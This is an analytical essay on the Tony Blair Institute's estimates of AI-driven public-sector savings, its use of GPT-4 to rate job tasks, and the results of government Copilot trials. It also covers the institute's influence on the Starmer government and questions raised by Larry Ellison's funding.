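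The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (July 2024) makes a new estimate based on individual tasks. It estimates that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. The table applies that saving to one full-time post of 37 hours a week, and then to the whole workforce.

| Step | Result | Assumption |
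|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can help with | 14.8 hours a week | The 40 per cent of tasks take 40 per cent of the time |
| Hours saved | 7.4 hours a week | AI halves the time these tasks take |
| Value per post | £9,600 a year | A £240 billion wage bill across 5 million full-time posts, or £48,000 each |
| Whole public sector | £48 billion a year | Everyone uses the tools fully |
| After exemptions | £41 billion a year | 2.3 million staff in short-staffed professions keep the time they save |
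| After running costs | £37 billion a year | AI costs £4 billion a year, and ministers cut posts to match the hours saved |

The exemption improves on the May paper. It covers doctors, nurses, care workers and some teachers, who TBI assumes would work less unpaid overtime instead of losing their jobs. But the cuts then fall on everyone else. TBI's total is about a million posts, while Dunton (2024) gives 1.15 million in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*. The public sector employs nearly 6 million people, so a million posts would be more than a quarter of the jobs outside the exempt professions.

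The savings would build up slowly. In the Tony Blair Institute's main July report, the net gain would reach £10 billion a year by the end of this Parliament and £34 billion by the end of the next. The costs, which now include redundancy payments, average £4 billion a year and then £7 billion. Over the first five years the programme would save a total of £15 billion. This estimate is much better than the one from May, when TBI promised around £190 billion after costs over a similar period, more than ten times as much.

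### GPT-4 as the judge

The day after Blair presented the July papers, 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research* reported that the workforce estimate came largely from OpenAI's GPT-4. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told the site that TBI "might as well be shaking" a Magic 8 Ball.

The paper's description of its method confirms the report. In passages quoted in PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024), TBI's researchers explain that they used GPT-4 to categorise 19,281 tasks in O*NET, an American database of what people do at work. They did this because the model had done poorly when they asked it directly which tasks AI could automate. They then gave it a first assessment of each task, based on those categories, and asked for its judgement. In the paper itself, TBI likens the approach to the wisdom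 of the crowd, because the model had learned from so much human writing.

TBI replied in a statement to PC Gamer that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results". It said its researchers wrote a rubric for the model and refined it on about 200 tasks, comparing the answers with expert assessments and published experiments, then applied it to the rest of the database and ran further checks. Blair had also told his audience that such predictions are not definitively precise.

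Bender's comparison is too harsh. A Magic 8 Ball gives random answers, whereas GPT-4's answers reflect a fair amount of knowledge about office work, and economists were already using it to rate tasks alongside human raters. But TBI's checks were limited. The 200 tasks are about 1 per cent of the database, and because the researchers adjusted the rubric on those tasks, agreement on them is little evidence of agreement on the other 19,000. TBI also compared its results with one empirical study and found a close match for management analysts and project managers. Both are desk jobs, the kind AI helps most, so the match is weak evidence that the results hold for prison officers or social workers.

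The ILO (2025), the UN's labour agency, used a more careful method. It surveyed 1,640 workers in Poland about the tasks they do, compared their answers with those of experts, and only then built an AI assistant to extend the ratings. Workers can misjudge automation too, but they know the job. TBI repeated its earlier method, using ChatGPT, for *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* in October 2024.

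### What the trials measured

The largest government trial gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024. In results the Government Digital Service published in June 2025, users estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6 per cent of a working day, whereas TBI's figure of a fifth would be nearly an hour and a half. The Department for Work and Pensions compared users with colleagues who had no licence and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day.

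The Department for Business and Trade reported in a 2025 evaluation that staff wrote and summarised faster with Copilot, but it found no robust evidence that the time saved had made them more productive. Users who analysed data in Excel were slower and less accurate than non-users.

The May paper claims that AI would save teachers about 12 hours a week, a quarter of their time, by speeding up lesson planning and marking. But the paper puts the time spent on those two jobs at 13 to 15 hours, so AI would have to do nearly all of both. In a randomised trial that the Education Endowment Foundation published in December 2024, science teachers with ChatGPT and a guide to using it cut their lesson-planning time by 31 per cent. The same reduction across all planning and marking would save a little over four hours a week, about a third of what TBI claimed.

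The hospital claim has a similar weakness. TBI calculated that two existing tools could cut bed occupancy from 92.8 per cent to roughly 85 per cent, the safe level. One of them, from the home-care company Cera, had reduced hospital admissions by 52 per cent among people whose carers used it. TBI applied the 52 per cent to everyone over 65, most of whom have no home carer.

These trials tested the tools of 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since. An agent that completes a whole piece of casework could save far more than an assistant that drafts emails, so the results don't set an upper limit on savings. They do count against TBI's estimates, which assumed only the technology of the time. Better evidence may come from AISI, which has piloted controlled tests with a representative sample of British workers doing tasks modelled on O*NET. Such tests are much closer to what TBI needed than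 asking a model.

Even a large time saving becomes money only if somebody cuts a budget. Twenty-six minutes a day across 17 people adds up to one full-time post, but all 17 are still needed. To save money, managers have to reorganise the work and then leave a vacancy unfilled or make someone redundant. If demand is rising, they will more likely use the time to shorten the queue. TBI accepts this and describes its savings as what ministers could have if they chose to "bank" them.

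Many officials don't use AI at work. Hill (2026), in *Why we need a Scaling State*, reports a 2025 survey of 1,265 civil servants in which 30 per cent said they did. Of those, 59 per cent at least sometimes used tools their department hadn't provided. Hill compares AI to electric motors, which did little for factories until managers redesigned the factory floor around them.

### The 2026 papers

The Tony Blair Institute's more recent work is closer to Hill's view. Its paper *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI* came out on 16 January 2026, within days of the government's retreat on compulsory digital identity. The paper recommends "universal digital ID" as the first of three foundations. Another is shared service platforms, such as a national health platform developed from the NHS App. A layer of live data above these would show managers where a service is starting to fail.

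Much of this was in the 2024 plan, but TBI now makes a different case for it. The executive summary has no headline total for savings. It presents the Reimagined State, TBI's name for the programme, as a theory of reform to follow those of Attlee, Thatcher and Blair. The new material is mostly about how government runs itself. Ministers would set thresholds and step in when live data crossed them, instead of relying on inspections after the event. Funding would go to whatever was shown to work instead of staying in each institution's budget.

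The paper also cites a good statistic for its case. Between 2019 and 2024 the resources going into public services rose by almost 25 per cent, while their output rose by 14 per cent. Its figures on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, are less encouraging. In May 2024 TBI put the backlog at 780,000 cases, including about 290,000 new claims that TBI thought AI could help clear in ten months. The January 2026 paper puts the whole backlog at about 827,000. The government never adopted TBI's plan, so the larger backlog isn't evidence against it, but the plan was always optimistic. Its price of under £100,000 covered only the computing, and it assumed that putting claims in a better order would let the same staff decide 30 per cent more of them.

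In September 2026 TBI added safety to the argument. Koopman (2026), in *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'*, describes reports that call for a much bigger system of independent testing alongside the overhaul of government. The reports came out during a public row over whether AI companies should slow down, and TBI warned that "doing less" could damage growth and national security. Macon-Cooney and his co-authors proposed a similar combination in June 2023, when they called for both a state laboratory and faster adoption.

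Macon-Cooney's name is harder to find on this later work. The January paper lists Oliver Large and Ryan Wain as its contributors and has a foreword by former Labour ministers John Reid and David Blunkett. Koopman attributes the September reports to TBI and quotes Blair on their argument.

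## Influence on government and the dispute over technology funding

Five days after Labour won the July 2024 general election, Blair told TBI's annual conference that there was "only one game changer", the technological revolution. New cabinet ministers Wes Streeting and Pat McFadden also appeared, Clarke (2024) reported for Politico. Keir Starmer's government soon put AI at the centre of its plans for growth and public services. TBI had access to ministers, and some of its staff worked inside government. But Starmer heard similar advice from others, so it is hard to say how much of the policy came from TBI. Critics also ask whether TBI's advice serves its largest known donor, Larry Ellison, who founded the software company Oracle.

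### Access to ministers

The best evidence of access concerns Peter Kyle, Starmer's first technology secretary and an adviser during Blair's second term. Geoghegan and Bulman (2025) obtained documents under freedom of information law and report in *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* that Blair privately told Kyle there was "no other route to growth" than AI. Blair also encouraged him to meet the Ellison Institute of Technology, a for-profit research institute in Oxford that Ellison funds. In May 2025 Kyle told his officials to work with TBI on the National Data Library, a planned service for sharing public data, and sent them TBI's "initial scoping work".

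Health policy is a second example. In May 2024 TBI proposed a "single front door" to NHS data, hosted outside the NHS but under government control. Within two months of the election, officials invited Charlotte Refsum, TBI's health policy director, to the Department of Health and asked her to help design a public consultation on patient data. She later had an official role in a working group for the government's ten-year NHS plan, which included both ideas. TBI was not their only advocate. Cathie Sudlow, a medical researcher, recommended a national health data service in an independent review in November 2024.

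Starmer also spoke privately with Blair, according to Dunn's *The silent coup* (2026). He had similar conversations with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who had advised Rishi Sunak on AI. Hassabis addressed the cabinet in November 2024, when ministers were facing budget cuts and looking for a way to improve services. Simon Case, then the head of the civil service, told Dunn that the presentations persuaded them AI was "the way out of this problem".

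### Secondments

*Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* (Shone, 2026), published by the news site openDemocracy in March 2026, describes the movement of staff between TBI and DSIT. Tom Westgarth, one of Macon-Cooney's co-authors on the June 2023 report, worked at the department for 11 months from November 2024 while TBI paid his salary. He was in the small team responsible for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Shone says Westgarth claimed on LinkedIn to have played a key role in drafting the plan, but the passage quoted from his page is about "delivering" it. TBI replied that Westgarth had announced the secondment at the time.

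The civil servant in the headline is Laura Gilbert, who had built a data science team in Downing Street and later led government work on AI. Shone reported that TBI hired her and sent her straight back to her old job. Gilbert said the secondment came from the Ellison Institute and was meant to help move her team into DSIT. She left after four months to become TBI's head of AI. Shone called this a potential loophole in the rules that stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues.

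Those rules do apply to people who leave permanently. Matthew Rycroft, the former top official at the Home Office, had to seek advice before taking a proposed commission from TBI, according to the Civil Service Commission (2026). The government told openDemocracy that its usual ethics rules covered all secondees and that it made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise.

Former TBI staff also took political posts. Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin report in *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair* that Kirsty Innes, who had run TBI's digital government unit, became a special adviser at DSIT in September 2025. She had worked at the think tank Labour Together between the two jobs, so her appointment is weaker evidence of TBI's influence than a secondment paid for by TBI.

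The Treasury gave TBI a more open role in February 2026, when it set up a panel of outside advisers that included TBI, IBM and Faculty, the AI company that had co-produced TBI's estimate of £200 billion in savings from AI. Dunton (2026), in *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use*, reports that one of the panel's tasks was to advise on spreading existing AI tools more consistently across departments. TBI and Faculty were now advising the ministry that would have to find the savings they had estimated.

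Neither investigation names Macon-Cooney in any of these contacts with government. His closest known link to the Action Plan is his earlier work with Westgarth.

### The Action Plan compared with TBI's proposals

The UK government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) on 13 January 2025. Clifford wrote the plan, which Kyle had commissioned as one of his first acts in office. Two days after its publication, the comment site UnHerd (2025) presented it as another case of Starmer following Blair.

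The table grades the main resemblances. "Documented" would mean that a record shows the government took the idea from TBI. "Plausible" means that TBI had made a similar proposal and had a way to reach the team. "In circulation" means that others had already proposed the idea or the government had already accepted it.

| TBI's proposal | Action Plan | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many accelerators for the AI Research Resource (2023) | At least 20 times the capacity by 2030 | Plausible |
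| A procurement agency that runs small trials and spreads what works (2023) | Quick money for pilots and a service to scale up successes, but no new agency | Plausible |
| A shared platform of AI tools for officials (2024) | A common set of AI tools for use across government | Plausible |
| Research leaders with ARIA's freedoms (2023) | Independent directors to allocate public compute, on the model of ARIA or its American forerunner | In circulation |
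| "AI mission control" in Number 10 (2024) | An AI lead for each of the government's missions, with support from DSIT | In circulation |
| Public data that departments can share (2024) | A National Data Library | In circulation |
| A state laboratory for AI safety (2023) | More support for AISI | In circulation |

None of these matches counts as documented. Westgarth's secondment gave TBI someone on the team, but he arrived four months after Kyle commissioned the plan and two months before it came out. No published draft or email links him to a particular recommendation.

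Most of the ideas in circulation have a clear source other than TBI. Clifford chaired ARIA, so he would have known how it worked without TBI's help. Labour had promised the National Data Library in its manifesto, and TBI's paper on the library came out a month after the plan. Microsoft also asked the next government for a central AI delivery unit, but it cited TBI's work, so TBI may have helped put that idea in circulation.

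The plan also departs from TBI's programme. Macon-Cooney and his co-authors had wanted to wind down the Alan Turing Institute's AI work, while Clifford asked ministers to consider its "full potential". The Sunday Post reported that TBI and Faculty wanted mission control running within the new government's first 100 days, but Number 10 never got it. The plan does not recommend digital identity, which Blair had urged on Starmer. Clifford was also more cautious about savings. He had said months earlier that government had no "holes" for AI to fill and that ministers would have to rebuild parts of the state, which would be painful.

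TBI therefore probably influenced the general direction of policy more than the details, and had more influence after January 2025 than before. Kyle's instruction to work with TBI on the data library is stronger evidence of its influence than anything in the Action Plan.

### Ellison's money

Published totals for Ellison's gifts range from $338 million to $375 million, mainly because they mix money paid with money promised. The table separates the two.

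| Year | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $33.8 million | Paid |
| 2022 | $44.0 million | Paid, against a promise of $49.4 million |
| 2023 | $52.5 million | Paid |
| 2024 | $70.0 million | Paid |
| Later years | About $148 million | Pledged |

Scoop's *Tony Blair* reports the 2021 payment and the promise for 2022. The other payments come from Kindora's *The Larry Ellison Foundation*, which draws on the foundation's tax filings. Kindora dates each of these payments a year later than the table does, but its labels seem to be a year late, because its totals for 2025 match the 2024 totals in ProPublica's *The Larry Ellison Foundation*.

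The payments for 2021 to 2023 total $130 million, which matches the figure from Agência Pública, a Brazilian partner in the New Statesman investigation. Agência Pública also reports $218 million in later pledges, which brings the total to $348 million, or about £257 million, the figure in most British coverage. The 2024 payment in the table is assumed to be part of the $218 million.

Clarke's $375 million covers everything Ellison pledged "over the years", so it may include gifts to TBI's American arm. Impala's *The Larry Ellison Foundation* puts those gifts at $25 million, which would explain nearly all of the gap. The lowest total, from InfluenceWatch's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*, is $10 million below the British figure for no obvious reason. Intellispect's *The Larry Ellison Foundation* lists $318 million in awards for a single year, but this apparently includes payments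 due later.

TBI says Ellison is one of many major funders, and its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025) describes a "diversified funding model" that strengthens its independence. The foundation's payment was equal to about 43 per cent of TBI's $161.3 million turnover in 2024, up from 36 per cent in 2023. TBI also earns money by advising governments, and accounting dates may shift these shares a little. Even so, it could not easily have managed without Ellison's money, because it ran a small deficit in 2024 and its reserves of $33.1 million were less than half of what he gave.

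The money funded rapid growth. The Tony Blair Institute had an average of 514 employees in 2022 and 719 in 2023, according to its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2023* (2024). The average rose to 786 in 2024.

### What Oracle and Faculty could gain

Oracle sells databases, cloud computing and software for health records. It has earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022, according to Tussell procurement data cited by Geoghegan and Bulman. It is also one of the main companies in Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre project (Fortune, 2026). A government that joined up its records and ran AI on them would need more of what Oracle sells.

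TBI has recommended linking data from the NHS, the Department for Work and Pensions and the tax authority, all of them Oracle customers. In February 2025 Ellison told Blair on stage in Dubai that countries should "unify all of their data" for AI, and he called the NHS's data too fragmented. Two weeks later TBI published a paper on the National Data Library in which it described Britain's data infrastructure as "fragmented and unfit for purpose".

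In an August 2024 paper on preparing the NHS for AI, TBI found "good reasons" to build new digital health records on an existing system run by Oracle. It called the alternative, a platform run by the American company Palantir, "a controversial option".

Faculty's interest is more direct than Oracle's, because it helped write a paper urging government to buy the kind of service it sells. It also lent Kyle a staff member one day a week during the 2024 election campaign, and Labour valued two months of this at £36,000. That October it sent someone to DSIT for four months. Since the election Faculty has won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, according to openDemocracy. The contracts came from the education and housing departments, and openDemocracy does not show that either secondee was involved in them.

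### The critics and the replies

Geoghegan and Bulman's investigation drew on interviews with 29 current and former TBI staff, most of them anonymous. One former senior adviser said that on technology policy "Oracle and TBI are inseparable". By 2023 the two organisations were holding joint retreats at TBI's London headquarters. Macon-Cooney sometimes attended, as did Awo Ablo, who came to sit on both boards. One TBI employee's job was "scaling and managing" the partnership, and a former colleague recalled Oracle staff booking meetings to "scope out opportunities".

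Several people said the culture changed as the money came in. Two recalled that sections about risk were cut from their draft reports. Marvin Akuagwuagwu, a former data analyst who spoke on the record, said senior colleagues dismissed his concerns about power supply and cybersecurity in African countries. One former employee recalled that officials in Kenya had heard so many pitches that they joked about "Uncle Larry". Others worried that governments would accept free Oracle services and later find it expensive to switch. Rwanda, where TBI has worked for more than 15 years, sought a replacement for its Oracle systems in 2021 because of their "very high cost".

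Macon-Cooney rejected the charge in 2024. "There is no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced," he said, in remarks quoted by Scoop. He added that the state was sometimes the best provider, but that if private companies could do more for a reform, "then we will say so".

The foundation's filings give him some support, since they describe the grants as being for "effective governance work in Africa", not for British policy papers. But a large gift for Africa lets an organisation spend its other income elsewhere, so ringfencing separates the accounts without removing the dependence. Ringfencing also doesn't answer the complaints from Kenya, because the money went to work on African government, according to the filings.

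TBI told the New Statesman that it and Oracle were separate entities, and that it did not advocate for Oracle's commercial interests or for "any tech provider". It said that governments alone chose their suppliers. The denial of advocacy is hard to reconcile with the August 2024 paper, in which TBI compares two suppliers' systems and speaks well of the donor's.

### Did donors shape the recommendations?

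An email from Oracle asking for a change would settle whether it influenced TBI's work, as would a draft that TBI had altered after a joint retreat or a recommendation that made sense only for Oracle's products. Geoghegan and Bulman published no such email, and they say there is no suggestion of illegality. The deleted passages on risk are worrying, but neither employee is reported as saying that Oracle asked for the cuts. The NHS paper comes closest to such evidence, but extending an existing system may well be cheaper than building one, and privacy groups had opposed Palantir's platform.

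The timing also counts against the idea that donations simply bought TBI's positions. Blair legislated for identity cards in 2006, and Macon-Cooney was arguing for a more technological state in 2019, before the largest gifts began. TBI's May 2024 design for public services left each department's data where it was, which differed from Ellison's advice to unify everything.

Some of Macon-Cooney's proposals would have restricted technology companies or raised their expenses. The June 2023 report raised the possibility of compulsory safety tests and bans on some capabilities. It also proposed identity checks on large cloud customers, which would have given Oracle extra work. TBI and Faculty later proposed that the state build its own AI for sensitive tasks, against the interests of companies hoping to sell AI to the government. These examples show that TBI did not simply repeat what the industry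 wanted. They are weaker evidence about Ellison's influence, because most of the burden would have fallen on companies that build frontier models, and Oracle is not a leading one.

A donor can also have influence without asking for anything. Ellison gave a very large sum to an organisation that already shared his enthusiasm for technology. It hired more people who agreed, and some who disagreed left. The advice could have become more favourable to companies like Oracle without anyone changing a recommendation. This explanation fits the staff's accounts better than direct instruction does. TBI's structure offers little protection against this kind of influence. Blair takes no salary, but he is executive chairman and the company's only subscribing member, so its independence depends heavily on his judgement.

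### From Starmer to Burnham

Starmer resigned on 22 June 2026. Blair wrote a 5,000-word essay on Labour's future, which the Institute for Government's *The Blair Necessities* jokingly treated as his entry into the leadership race. TBI had been close to Starmer's team, so the change of prime minister put its position in doubt. Andy Burnham took office in July with a programme he calls "Manchesterism", which stresses regional investment, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) expected him to be less vocal on technology than Starmer.

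Burnham has since spoken out about AI, but mostly about keeping it under human control, whereas TBI's case to Starmer began with growth and savings. Burnham and TBI both want more independent testing, but TBI's September warning against "doing less" makes the institute an awkward ally for him.

The public may not learn for some time how much access TBI has to Burnham. Kyle's dealings with Blair became public through freedom of information requests, months after the two men met.
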